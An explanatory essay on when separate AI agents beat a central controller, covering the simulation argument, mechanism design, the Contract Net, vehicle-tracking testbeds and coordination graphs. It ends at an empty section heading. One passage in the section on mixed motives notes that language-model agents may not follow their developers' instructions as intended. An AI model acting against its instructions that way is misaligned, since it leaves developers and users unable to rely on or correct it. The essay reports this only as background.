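# Multiagent Systems and Central Control: When Separate AI Agents with Different Goals Are Needed

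## Central control and separate agents: the basic comparison

Many practical problems involve several people, machines or places. A hospital has to fit patients, nurses and X-ray machines into one timetable. A tyre manufacturer depends on another company for its lug nuts. A team of robots has to search a building without sending two robots into the same room. A developer can give the whole problem to one program, which collects all the information and decides what everybody does. The developer can instead divide it among several programs that each look after one person, machine or place and coordinate with one another.

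The field of multiagent systems, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), studies the divided approach. Economists have long studied the closely related question of what a head office should decide and what it should leave to its departments or to other firms. Now that people delegate everyday tasks to AI agents that run on language models, the choice between central and divided control also arises for things like shared calendars and budgets. For tasks like these, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent for a whole group of users with one agent for each user.

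### Terms

An agent is a program that takes in information and chooses actions towards a goal. AI researchers have no single accepted definition. Stone and Veloso (2000), in *Multiagent Systems*, a survey of the field, used a slightly wider one that takes in robots: an entity with goals, actions and knowledge of its domain, situated in an environment. The person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts is its principal. (Economists who write about firms often use "principal" for the owner at the centre instead.)

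A central controller is a single decision-maker that receives all the information and chooses every action, however many machines it controls. If a dozen robots send what they sense to one process and follow its orders, Stone and Veloso count that process as the only agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which deals with language models, similarly defines a single-agent system as one in which a single reasoning loop handles everything the system perceives and does.

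Local information is what one agent knows and the others do not know unless it tells them. A joint action is a combination of one action from each agent. If three people can each turn up at one of four times, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 joint actions, and all three people meet in only four of them.

A multiagent system's design, information, decisions and goals can each be central or divided. One team may write all the programs, or every company may write its own. The information may be held in one place or in many. One program may choose every agent's action, or each agent may choose its own. The agents may all work towards the same result or towards different ones.

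A system can divide some of these four things without dividing the others. Durfee and Rosenschein's *Distributed Problem Solving and Multi-Agent Systems* discusses a network of sensing stations that track vehicles. The stations share one goal, a map of all the traffic, but each sees only its own area and works out its own local map. Even with a shared goal, stations that are trying to help can flood one another with superfluous messages or send a neighbour off on an unimportant task. In the arrangement that Paliskara and colleagues call a coordinator, one agent receives every user's request and makes every decision, but the users still want different things. In the tyre example all four are divided, since each company has its own programmers, data, authority and interests.

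Goals are the hardest of the four to classify, because people can agree at one level and disagree at another. A union and an employer may both want to sign a contract but want opposite terms. Durfee and Rosenschein used a case like this to show that having a common goal does not clearly separate cooperative systems from other systems.

### A meeting of three people

Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose one of four slots for a meeting. Each slot has an inconvenience score for each person, where 0 means no trouble.

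| | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 5 | 2 | 9 |
| Ben | 8 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cleo | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 14 | 10 | 5 | 12 |

Each person knows only the costs in their own row, which makes each row local information. Ana's favourite is slot 1, Ben's is slot 4 and Cleo's is slot 3, so if they all turned up at their favourite times, nobody would meet.

A central controller that knows all twelve numbers adds up each column and picks slot 3, which has a total cost of 5. The next best, slot 2, has a total cost of 10. Ana and Ben each have a cost of 2 that they would have avoided at their favourite time, and Cleo gets the slot she wanted.

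Adding the columns is a decision about values. It treats a cost of 2 to Ana as being as bad as a cost of 2 to Ben, and it allows a very bad slot for one person if the others gain enough. Another controller might minimize the largest individual cost. Here that rule also leads to slot 3, where nobody's cost is above 2, but with other numbers the two rules could choose different slots. Any controller that serves several principals needs some rule of this kind, and centralizing the decision does not determine which rule to use.

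### The simulation argument

There is a simple argument that a central controller can always do at least as well as a group of separate agents. Suppose the controller knows everything that any of the agents knows, has unlimited computing power, and every agent obeys it. It can then work out what the agents would have said to one another and what each would have done, and order those actions, which gives the same result as letting the agents act for themselves. If the controller finds a better plan, it can order that instead.

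In symbols, let *x* stand for all the information (the twelve numbers, in the meeting example) and let *C*(*a*, *x*) be the cost of joint action *a*. However the agents talk and decide, their procedure ends in some joint action *g*(*x*). The controller can choose any joint action, *g*(*x*) among them, so

min over *a* of *C*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *C*(*g*(*x*), *x*).

If the agents toss coins along the way, the controller can toss the same coins.

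Suppose three agents represent Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each agent crosses out the slot that is worst for its own principal, and the group takes the earliest slot left. Ana's agent crosses out slot 4 and the other two cross out slot 1, so the meeting takes place in slot 2, at a total cost of 10. A controller with the whole table could follow the same steps and reach slot 2, but it could also add up the columns and choose slot 3, which lowers the total cost by 5. If the agents had used a better procedure and chosen slot 3 themselves, the controller would only have tied with them, so the comparison shows only that central control is never worse.

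"Worse" here means worse by the measure *C*. A controller that has a different aim, such as its owner's convenience, can easily leave Ana, Ben and Cleo worse off than three agents of their own would.

The revelation principle in economics is a more careful version of this argument. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) explains it by imagining a trustworthy mediator to whom everyone reports in confidence. The people in any institution, such as a market or a committee, may reach an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone, even if some of them are lying or disobeying. The mediator asks everyone for the truth, then works out what they would have reported in the original institution, truthfully or not, and how the institution would have responded. It recommends that each person do what they would have done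 after that response. Nobody has a reason to lie to the mediator, because it already uses the report that serves each person best.

This version does not assume that people are honest and obedient, but its guarantee is weaker. The mediator matches whatever the same people could have achieved under any other set of rules, though it may not match a controller that could read everyone's mind.

The principle creates a problem for the theory of organisations. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, points out that any way of spreading authority through a company has a centralised equivalent, in which employees only report to headquarters and carry out instructions, leaving managers no decisions to make. Williamson (2014), in *The limits of firms*, asks why a large firm cannot do everything that several small ones do, and more. Foss (2006), in *Is Selective Intervention Really "Impossible"?*,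 describes the thought experiment behind this question, in which one large firm copies the small firms in everything and steps in only where it expects a net gain. If a firm could do this, a single firm would run the whole economy. No such firm exists, so something in the argument must fail in practice. Williamson's answer was that incentives weaken when an independent business becomes part of a larger one.

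The argument applies more literally to language models. In a common design, several agents take turns at a task, each with its own instructions and tools but all running on the same model. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) proves that a single agent can play all these parts in sequence, changing its instructions at every step, and produce the same transcripts with the same probabilities. The proof assumes that a tool always returns the same result for the same input, that the choice of which agent goes next depends only on the visible record, and that any randomness in the model's output is shared. It does not cover teams that mix different models. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using information theory.

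### Where the argument can fail

The plain simulation argument, the one with the all-knowing controller, rests on four premises:

1. The controller can compute the answer.
2. The information can reach it.
3. People will reveal that information truthfully.
4. Everyone follows its orders.

The computation is trivial with three people and four slots, but the argument doesn't account for problems too big to compute centrally. Recent proofs about language-model systems have the same gap. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, discuss a theorem that no network of agents can beat a central decision-maker with the same information, and note that it assumes the decision-maker has unlimited capacity. When they limit that capacity, dividing a long task can work better.

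The information may also fail to reach the controller. Goldman and Zilberstein (2008), who studied groups of decision-makers that each see only part of a situation, observed that constant reporting to one controller can saturate the communication network. Even one missing report can matter. If Ana's row never arrives, the controller sees totals of 14, 5, 3 and 3. Slots 3 and 4 now look equally good, and if the controller picks slot 4, the true cost is 12.

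The owners of information may also withhold or distort it, even when it could easily reach the controller. In Stone and Veloso's version of the tyre example, neither company wants to give its internal details to a system designer from the other. People who do answer may misreport, as Ben might to get slot 4. Myerson gives an example with one seller and one buyer. The object is worth either $0 or $80 to the seller and either $20 or $100 to the buyer, all equally likely, and the mediator sets a price halfway between their reported values. A seller with a value of $0 can expect a profit of $30 by reporting honestly and $45 by claiming $80. The mediator can remove this incentive to lie by changing the prices and sometimes refusing a trade. But under the best plan of this type that Myerson finds, a trade that would have benefited both sides still falls through one time in twelve.

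That loss comes from the seller's and buyer's private knowledge, and by the revelation principle they could not avoid it by bargaining without the mediator. So a temptation to lie is not by itself a case for separate agents. The case is stronger if people do not trust the centre with their information at all, because the proof assumes a trustworthy mediator. Mookherjee lists further assumptions behind the principle: the centre can commit to a plan in advance, communication and complicated contracts cost nothing, and the people below do not collude.

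The controller's orders may not be followed. Ben, for example, may hear that the meeting is in slot 3 and stay away. This is a small worry when the controller runs the machines directly, but a larger one when it depends on effort that it cannot observe. The controller in the simulation argument also never crashes, but a real one may. Stone and Veloso give this as a separate reason for having several agents, since a single failure can bring down the whole system if one process controls everything.

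The case for separate agents therefore depends on which premise fails, and a failed premise does not guarantee that they do better than central control. Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1997), in *Contract Complexity, Incentives, and the Value of Delegation*, show that either arrangement can be better when contracts are costly. They drop the assumption that contracts cost nothing and allow a contract to cover only a limited number of contingencies, so the centre can no longer make full use of what its subordinates know. A manager with the authority to deal with the other subordinates can act on everything he or she knows, but tends to buy too little from them in order to get a better price. Under certain conditions, including that the centre can monitor the manager's own contribution, the gain in flexibility is larger than this loss and delegation does better. If the centre sees only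 the output of the whole team, central control can do better.

None of the four premises requires the agents to have different goals. Stone and Veloso list both conflicting goals and proprietary information when they describe the problems that require a multiagent system. Their hospital example is about goals. Nurses may want to shorten a patient's stay, while X-ray operators may want to keep their machines busy, so each group should have its own agent. But a controller that knew what every employee wanted could weigh those wishes against each other, as it weighs Ana's costs against Ben's and Cleo's. Under the simulation argument, the hospital needs separate agents only if at least one of the premises is false there.

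The meeting example shows that dividing information and decisions among agents is separate from giving them different goals. Suppose each of three agents has one row of the table. If all three try to find the slot with the lowest total, they are collaborative agents, because they share a goal even though each sees only part of the situation. If each tries to get the lowest cost for its own principal, they are self-interested. The information and decisions are divided the same way in both cases. Too many slots to compare, too few messages, or a reluctance to show anyone the whole table might each be a reason to use three agents instead of one controller. Whether any of these is also a reason to give the agents conflicting goals is a separate question.

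## How AI research moved from one problem solver to many agents

### From one reasoner to cooperating specialists

Early AI research mostly studied one program working alone to prove a theorem, play chess or plan a robot's route. STRIPS, a planning program that Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson published in 1971, is typical. It started from a description of the world and a list of what each of the robot's actions would change, and it searched for a sequence of actions that led to the goal. Anything an action was not listed as changing stayed the same in the program's description of the world, so the program could not plan around a second robot that was moving the same boxes.

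By the mid-1970s, as Durfee and Rosenschein recount, programmers had had some success storing knowledge in small, separate pieces, and they began to think of a program as a group of cooperating specialists. The best-known example was Hearsay-II, a system for understanding speech built at Carnegie Mellon University. One specialist stored knowledge about how sounds form syllables, another about how syllables form words, and another about which words can follow one another in a sentence. They communicated only through a shared area of memory called the blackboard, which each could read and write. When one specialist wrote that a stretch of sound might be the word "are", the grammar specialist could predict the next word, and a third could check that prediction against the sound.

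Hearsay-II divided expertise among specialists but kept control in one place. All the information was on one blackboard, and a scheduler chose which specialist worked next. By the definition in the previous section, Hearsay-II was still a central controller, though programmers had built it from separate parts.

Carl Hewitt and his colleagues at MIT proposed a more thorough division in 1973. Their programs consisted of "actors", each with its own private memory. An actor that receives a message can send messages to other actors, create new ones, and set how it will handle the next message. There is no blackboard and no scheduler with access to everything. Actors were a general model of computing, not a method for solving a particular problem, but they showed that a program could run without central control.

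Computer networks then made it practical to put the specialists on different machines. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) defined this new research area, distributed problem solving, as the cooperative solution of problems by a decentralized group of loosely connected problem solvers. No solver has enough information to do the whole job, and each spends most of its time computing rather than communicating.

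### The Contract Net

When work is spread over many machines, there has to be a way to decide which machine does what. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) proposed that the machines decide this among themselves, as a builder finds subcontractors. An agent with a task to hand out is the manager for that task, and the agent that carries it out is the contractor. These roles are temporary, and an agent can be a manager for one task and a contractor for another at the same time.

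Smith's example comes from a simulated network that maps vehicle traffic over a large area. Some agents have a lot of computing power but no sensors, while others have sensors but can do little with the data. The first group needs signal features from the second, and the two groups find each other in four steps.

1. **Announcement.** Agent 25, a manager, broadcasts a short description of the task and its own position. The message also lists who may bid (agents with sensors in area A), what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor) and a deadline.
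2. **Bid.** Each sensor agent ranks the announcements it has heard by the distance to the manager. It waits until just before the deadline of the nearest manager, in case a closer one turns up, and then bids. Agent 42 offers three sensors, two of type S and one of type T.
3. **Award.** Agent 25 compares the bids, looking for a group of contractors that covers its area with a good mixture of sensors. It gives agent 42 a contract to use the two sensors of type S.
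4. **Report.** Agent 42 sends back its results, either all at once or in instalments. A contractor may also split its task and announce the parts, which makes it the manager for those.

Sensor agents and managers judge a contract differently. A sensor agent prefers a nearby manager because communication is easier, while a manager wants sensors that are well spread out. Neither needs to know how the other ranks its options. Information and decisions are split among the agents, but they have no conflict over the final result because they are all trying to produce the same traffic map.

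No money changes hands either. As Durfee and Rosenschein point out, an agent in the Contract Net never asks why it should do a task for someone else, and it gives an honest estimate of how well it would do. (Later systems added prices, which changed the character of the bidding.)

Smith worked hard to limit message traffic. The list of who may bid stops unsuitable agents from replying, and the list of what a bid must contain keeps bids short. A manager that already knows the right agent can offer it the contract directly, without bidding. When most agents are busy, task announcements only fill up the channels, so the protocol lets an idle agent advertise itself instead, and a manager with a suitable task waiting sends it an award.

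### How helpful agents leave important tasks undone

All the agents in the Contract Net are cooperative, yet an urgent task may still receive no bids. Smith gives three possible reasons. Every agent may be busy, since only idle agents bid. A suitable idle agent may rank another task higher. Or no agent may be able to do the task, perhaps because the manager set the requirements too high.

A manager that gets no reply can't tell which of these cases it faces, but the right response depends on the case. Repeating the announcement later makes sense if every agent is busy, but not if none is able to do the task. Smith therefore let managers demand an immediate answer, so that agents can reply that they are busy, ineligible or more interested in something else. If every reply is "ineligible", the manager can relax its requirements.

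Better replies do not prevent every failure of this kind. Suppose agent A can do both sensing and arithmetic, while agent B can do only arithmetic. An urgent sensing task is already on offer when another agent announces a routine calculation. In Smith's simulation, an agent choosing between different types of task bid on the newest one, because older tasks had probably gone to other agents. Both A and B therefore bid on the calculation, and A wins because it is faster. The sensing task must then wait, because B has no sensor. A central scheduler with information about both tasks and both agents would have assigned the sensing task to A and the calculation to B.

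A task can also be delayed after an agent has accepted it. Bids in Smith's system were binding, and an agent could have several outstanding at once, so it sometimes won more than one contract. It then worked through them in order of arrival, so an urgent contract could wait behind the others. Smith considered letting agents refuse awards, but this would have required extra messages. He also considered limiting each agent to one open bid, but this would have left agents idle while they waited for answers.

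These failures come from what each agent can see and when it has to commit itself. Giving everyone the same goal doesn't remove them.

### Tracking vehicles from incomplete data

The Contract Net suits problems that split into fairly independent tasks, but is less suited to those where nobody can tell in advance which tasks are worth doing. Victor Lesser and Daniel Corkill at the University of Massachusetts worked on such problems, where agents have to interpret unreliable data together.

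Researchers had first split Hearsay-II among three agents, each of which heard part of the utterance. *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network* (Corkill and Lesser, 1984) describes two problems with this arrangement. An agent that had already found a good interpretation of its part had no way to switch to other work, so it kept producing worse ones. And an agent with noisy data often reached a wrong answer quickly and sent it to agents with better data, which then wasted time on it.

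*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) describes a simulator the researchers built to study such problems systematically and compare designs. Its simulated stations detect vehicles with acoustic sensors, and each station runs a complete Hearsay-II-style system. The researchers could vary the stations' ability, the communication channels and the errors in the data.

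The sensors' areas can overlap, so two stations may hear the same vehicle. Each station works out a tentative piece of track from the data it has and sends that to its neighbours instead of all its raw data. The neighbours use it to extend or correct their own pieces.

One type of error was a "ghost track", a series of false detections that line up like the path of a real vehicle. Suppose the northern station picks up a ghost track heading south, and nothing in its own data looks wrong. If it sends the track to the southern station, the southern station may look for a continuation and neglect a real lorry elsewhere in its area. But if the ghost track crosses the strip that both stations can hear, the southern station should have detected the vehicle too, and its failure to do so is evidence that the vehicle does not exist. Sharing partial results can therefore spread an error or correct it,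 depending on how the receiving station uses them.

The researchers judged a network by its overall output. According to Durfee and Rosenschein, the usual measure was how long the stations took to produce a correct account of the vehicles' movements. Researchers also measured how much the stations communicated and how well the network coped with late or missing messages and with the loss of a station.

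Corkill and Lesser report that exchanging tentative results worked in speech, vehicle tracking and traffic light control. The agents communicated less and spent less time waiting for one another than in a conventional distributed design, where each machine waits for complete and correct input. Both designs divide the work among machines, so the comparison does not show that either beats a single fast computer with all the data.

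They also concluded that working out the best activity for every station takes more effort than it is worth, even in a small network. Instead, they gave each station a general role, such as an area to cover and a list of neighbours to report to, and let it work out the details. A setting in the simulator determined how much weight a station gave to its role, its neighbours' requests and its own findings. The roles only had to be good enough, which Corkill and Lesser illustrate with a comparison from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon, between searching a haystack for the sharpest needle and searching for one "sharp enough to sew with".

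A person or procedure still has to assign the roles. Corkill and Lesser considered having a single "designer" station do this, and also dividing the job among all the stations. A network can therefore combine a central plan that rarely changes with local decisions that change all the time.

### The reliability argument

Corkill and Lesser rejected a controller for the whole network on grounds of reliability. If part of the network fails, the rest should keep working with somewhat worse results, which it could not do if the controller failed. Smith made a similar argument for the Contract Net. No single failure can stop the bidding altogether, and a manager that detects the loss of a contractor can announce the task again.

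Suppose, for illustration, that any computer has a 1% chance of failing on a given day, independently of the others. With one central controller, there is a 1% chance of losing the whole traffic map. With ten stations that each map a tenth of the area, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%, but usually only a tenth of the map is lost. Splitting the map therefore makes losses smaller but more frequent, and the average loss is 1% of the map either way. If the stations' sensors overlap, neighbours can fill part of the gap.

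A second controller, ready to take over, would also help. The probability that both fail on the same day would be 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand. So the argument is strong against a controller without a backup but weaker against central control in general. A backup needs a constantly updated copy of the information, and one power cut or software error may stop both machines. But the same software error can also stop ten stations that run the same program.

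Dividing control does not remove every weak point either. In the Contract Net, a manager keeps the records of the contracts it has given out. If that manager fails, the manager above it can give the larger task to another agent, but no agent can do this for the manager at the top.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, studying air traffic control in the same years, tried something between the two arrangements. They simulated aircraft that had to avoid collisions without a controller on the ground, and compared four strategies of cooperation. In some of these, the aircraft in danger of colliding chose one of the group, such as the one with the most room to manoeuvre, to work out a new flight plan. That aircraft acted as a central controller for a few planes for a few minutes, and the others could choose a replacement if it dropped out.

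### When agents stopped doing as they were told

By then researchers called their field distributed AI. They held its first workshop at MIT in 1980 and two more by 1983. Nearly all of the researchers started from a problem and asked how several machines could solve it together. Durfee and Rosenschein explain that they rarely worried about obedience because the agents were programmed computers, and it was natural to assume that they would do what they had been built to do.

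Yet many of the ideas came from human organisations, where people don't always share work or tell the truth. In the mid-1980s some researchers stopped assuming that agents would do so. They took the idea of a rational agent, one that acts for its own benefit, from economics and game theory, and asked when such agents would still reach agreements. Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth's "Deals among Rational Agents" (1985) was an early example.

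The change was often in the questions researchers asked, even when their systems were similar. Durfee and Rosenschein compare two methods for combining agents' local plans into a joint plan. In both, the agents exchange parts of their plans, look for connections between them and adjust. The researchers who developed partial global planning asked how quickly the agents coordinated and what happened when messages were late or a machine broke down. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein, who developed the other method, asked what happened when an agent lied to get a better plan for itself, and they ignored late messages and breakdowns.

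Research on distributed problem solving kept the agents fixed and varied the environment, while the newer research kept the environment fixed and varied the agents. Durfee and Rosenschein warn that this is a simplification, but they see a practical reason for holding one side fixed, because an experimenter who changes everything at once learns little. As a result, success in one kind of research is little evidence of success in the other. For example, a network that keeps working when radios break may be easy to cheat, and rules that liars cannot exploit may need more messages than the radios can carry.

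"Multiagent system" originally referred only to the newer research, not to distributed problem solving. By 1994, when Durfee and Rosenschein wrote, people were using it for almost any system with several interacting parts, from groups of humans to clusters of rules inside one program. The organisers of a forthcoming conference on multiagent systems had listed distributed AI as one of its topics, although "multiagent system" had begun as the name of a branch of distributed AI. Durfee and Rosenschein wanted the field to agree on separate terms again, but it did not, and the broad meaning is now the usual one.

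This history may partly explain why people confuse two claims. Saying that a problem needs a multiagent system can mean, in the narrow sense, that it needs agents with their own interests or, in the broad sense, only that it needs several agents, which could all be working for the same result. The vehicle-tracking stations are a multiagent system only in the broad sense.

### The standard reasons for using several agents

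By the late 1990s the field had a fairly standard list of reasons for using more than one agent. Some concern limits on what a central controller can do. Others concern the cost and difficulty of building and maintaining software, which matter a lot in practice but are not evidence that central control is impossible.

| Reason | Limit or convenience? |
|---|---|
| The problem is too large for one agent's knowledge or computing power | Limit on computation |
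| The information starts out in many places | Limit on communication, if sending it all to one place is too slow or costly |
| One central machine may be overloaded or fail | Limit, though faster machines and backups can ease it |
| Different people or organisations have their own agents | Limit on information or authority, if they will not hand these over |
| Experts or specialist programs are in different places | Limit if nobody can bring their knowledge together, otherwise convenience |
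| Old systems have to work together | Mostly convenience |
| Separate parts are easier to repair, extend and reuse | Convenience |

A company may choose separate agents because they are a convenient way to keep using old systems. For example, its stock-control and accounting programs may have been written decades apart and be unable to exchange data. Rewriting both as one program could be too expensive. Instead, programmers can put a "wrapper" around each, a layer of software that translates between the old program and the messages other agents use. This gives the company two agents, though one program might do just as well if the company were starting from nothing.

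Distributed expertise is harder to classify. Designing a building involves structural engineering, electrical wiring and the layout of rooms. If three existing programs contain this knowledge, a single designer could in principle run all three and make every choice, much as the scheduler in Hearsay-II chose among its specialists. If three people hold the knowledge and can't write it all down, the designer has to keep asking them and may end up only passing on their decisions.

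A need for speed also doesn't by itself require more than one decision-maker. It may be easier to use twenty computers than to build one that is twenty times as fast, but the twenty can each work on part of a calculation and return their answers to one controller.

Personal agents, such as one that keeps its user's calendar, come closest to needing different goals, because each works for a different person. The other reasons on the list apply equally to agents that share a goal.

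### Mixed motives and language models

There is a large middle ground between full agreement and full conflict, where agents gain from cooperating but disagree about the terms. In 1997 Sarit Kraus argued that researchers should study these mixed motives as well as agents with a common interest. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues took up the argument in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). At the time, the most famous results in multiagent learning came from games such as chess, Go and two-player poker, in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

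Such games had attracted researchers partly because the theory is unusually simple. A player can calculate a strategy that guarantees a certain result whatever the opponent does. But the players have no reason to cooperate. Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to classify the research cited by papers in different fields. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (where programs learn by trial and error), about 10–15% of citations to multiagent research were to papers on pure conflict. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multiagent research.

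They think that pure conflict is rare, both among possible games and in life. Two players with two choices each can face 144 games, counting only how each player ranks the four outcomes, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. This count does not show how often each game comes up, so the claim about life rests more on their examples. In one, a driver needs to cross several lanes of busy traffic. A second driver is willing to make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not settle in that lane. Both can gain if the second driver has some reason to believe the first will keep moving.

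Language models have brought both older lines of research back into use. When a developer splits a programming job among several language-model agents, the agents have one task and one principal, as in distributed problem solving. In Corkill and Lesser's three-agent speech system, one agent's wrong results distracted the others, and the developer has to prevent the same problem. When each member of a group has a personal agent, as in one arrangement that Paliskara and colleagues tested, the agents may have to bargain, which was the subject of multiagent systems research in the narrow sense.

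Programmers in the 1980s had reason to assume that agents would obey, because they wrote the rules by which a station bid for tasks or shared its results. That reason is weaker for language model agents, even when they all work for the same person. Developers train a language model on examples and then give it instructions in ordinary language, which it may not follow as they intended.

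## Limits on computation

### How quickly the combinations multiply

The simulation argument assumes that the central controller can compute the best joint action. The meeting example has only 64 joint actions, but *n* agents with *k* actions each have *k*ⁿ joint actions, so the number grows exponentially with *n*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of ten agents with five actions each, which have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 joint actions.

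A computer that checks a million joint actions a second can check all 9.8 million joint actions of ten agents in about ten seconds. Twenty agents have about 95 trillion joint actions, which would take the same computer three years. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only four more agents in the same time. Planning two steps ahead for ten agents involves as many combinations as planning one step for twenty, because any of the 9.8 million joint actions can follow any other or itself.

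Choosing actions for many agents is hard when one agent's best choice depends on what the others do, not simply because there are many combinations. Suppose ten people each choose one of five dishes for lunch, and nobody cares what the others eat. There are 9,765,625 possible orders, but a controller can find the best one by looking at 50 scores, five for each person.

### Bounded rationality and nearly separate parts

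Long before multiagent systems became a field, Herbert Simon argued in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that the theory of choice should account for a decision-maker's limited ability to calculate and predict, as well as the limits that the outside world imposes. People can at best crudely approximate the perfect rationality that game theory assumes. Simon later called this bounded rationality.

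Bounded rationality affects each department as well as the head office. Replacing one limited planner with ten helps only if the problem splits into parts that they can handle. In *The architecture of complexity* (1962), Simon argued that many complex systems split like this, though not perfectly. A system is "nearly decomposable" if the interactions between its parts are weak compared with the interactions within them.

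Simon's example is a building with thick walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles in each room. Heat evens out quickly within a room but slowly between rooms. *Complex systems* (2011) summarises the theory in two propositions: that each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and that it depends on them only in aggregate in the long run. Someone predicting a cubicle's temperature over the next few minutes can therefore ignore the other rooms. Over a whole day the other rooms matter, but a rough temperature for each is enough.

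Paul Cilliers, introducing a reprint of Simon's essay, thought this a little optimistic. The connections that cut across the parts are nonlinear, so their effects are hard to predict in any general way. Near decomposability therefore has to be checked for each problem, and later researchers found ways to measure it.

### Planning over time

The usual model for planning over time is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a reward for taking each action in each state, and the probability that an action taken in one state leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the planner looks for one that maximizes the total reward. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

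If *V*(*s*) is the most that a planner can expect to collect from state *s* onwards, then

*V*(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *V*(*s′*) ],

where *R* is the reward, *P* is the probability of moving to state *s′*, and the sum runs over all the possible next states. The best action is the one with the highest reward now plus expected value later.

Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996), extended this model to a group. In the multiagent version, *a* is a joint action, every agent sees the full state, and they all share one reward. One planner can then solve the problem as if a single agent controlled everything. The agents can also each work out the answer for themselves, but they need some way to choose between equally good joint actions. Two robots that meet in a corridor can pass if both keep left or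 both keep right, but may collide if each chooses a side separately. A planner can simply announce one of the two, or the robots can follow a convention. (Planning becomes much harder when agents cannot share what they see, which is a limit on communication.)

Guestrin, Koller and Parr, in *Multiagent Planning with Factored MDPs* (2001), used a network of computers as a test problem. Each machine is good, faulty or dead, and is either idle, busy or has just finished a job, so it has nine possible conditions. An agent for each machine decides whether to reboot it. Rebooting repairs the machine but loses any job it is running, and a dead machine makes its neighbours more likely to fail. The network earns 1 for each finished job. With 30 machines there are 9³⁰ states, or more than 10²⁸, and about a billion joint actions. No computer could store a separate value for every state, so a planner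 needs a method that avoids doing so.

### How loose coupling helps

A problem is loosely coupled if each agent's best choice depends on only a few of the others. Suppose three delivery vans, A, B and C, can each leave early or late. A and B share one loading bay, and B and C share another. The table gives a score for each pair, and the aim is to maximize the sum of the A–B and B–C scores.

| | B leaves early | B leaves late |
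|---|---|---|
| A leaves early | 1 | 4 |
| A leaves late | 6 | 1 |
| C leaves early | 2 | 7 |
| C leaves late | 3 | 1 |

A planner doesn't have to list all eight joint actions. It can start with C, whose best choice depends only on B. If B leaves early, C should leave late, for a score of 3. If B leaves late, C should leave early, for a score of 7. The planner can then drop C from the problem and keep just those two scores.

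It then does the same for B. If A leaves early, B can leave early for 1 + 3 = 4 or late for 4 + 7 = 11, so B should leave late. If A leaves late, B can leave early for 6 + 3 = 9 or late for 1 + 7 = 8, so B should leave early. The best total is 11 if A leaves early and 9 if A leaves late, so A should leave early. It then works back to find that B should leave late and C should leave early. The highest single score for A and B was 6, but choosing it would have lowered the total to 9.

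This method is called variable elimination. Guestrin and colleagues apply it to a coordination graph, a diagram with a dot for each agent and a line between any two that must coordinate directly. To eliminate an agent, the method finds its best reply to every combination of its neighbours' actions and stores the resulting scores in a smaller table.

For ten agents in a chain with five actions each, eliminating one agent requires checking 5 × 5 = 25 entries. Nine eliminations require 225 checks, and choosing the last agent's action requires five more. These 230 checks are enough to find the best of the 9.8 million combinations.

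### What happens as the graph gets denser

The saving shrinks when the graph contains loops. Guestrin and colleagues give the example of four agents in a square. An agent at one corner has two neighbours, so its best reply depends on both of them. Eliminating that agent leaves a table that links the two neighbours, which were not directly connected before. If each agent has five actions, this step requires checking 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations of actions.

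The cost depends on the induced width, which is the largest number of neighbours that any agent still has when its turn comes, including the links that earlier eliminations created. If the induced width is *w*, the largest step looks at *k*^(*w*+1) entries. For ten agents with five actions each, the totals are:

| Coordination graph | Induced width | Entries in the largest step | Entries in all |
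|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 1 | 25 | 230 |
| Star, with the centre last | 1 | 25 | 230 |
| Ring | 2 | 125 | 1,030 |
| Every agent linked to every other | 9 | 9,765,625 | 12,207,030 |

In the fully linked graph, elimination takes slightly more work than checking every joint action. The order in which agents are eliminated can matter as much as the number of links. In the star, eliminating the central agent first would create a table covering all nine other agents, and that step alone would require checking 9.8 million entries.

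Elimination on a graph can also require a lot of computation when no agent has many neighbours. In a ten-by-ten grid, each agent has at most four, but even the best elimination order has an induced width of ten. With five actions per agent, the largest step involves about 49 million entries. A computer can manage that, but not a search through all 5¹⁰⁰ joint actions, or elimination on a grid twice as wide and twice as tall.

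Planners can save time by giving up the guarantee of finding the best answer. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes a method called max-plus, in which neighbouring agents in a graph repeatedly send each other scores for their possible actions. Two sweeps of messages find the best joint action if the graph has no loops, but the result is only approximate if it does. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar method on graphs with loops, and limits how much each message can change between rounds (damping) to help the scores settle.

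For their computer network, Guestrin and colleagues combined elimination with another approximation. They assumed that the value of a state is roughly a sum of small functions, each depending on one machine or a pair of neighbours. This reduces the problem to finding a weight for each function. Such a sum is not guaranteed to be accurate in general, but in these tests the resulting policies came close to an upper limit on what any policy could achieve. For a given type of network, running time grew in proportion to the number of machines. On one denser network, a "ring of rings", the version with pairs required too much computation to run.

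### Coupling matters more than numbers

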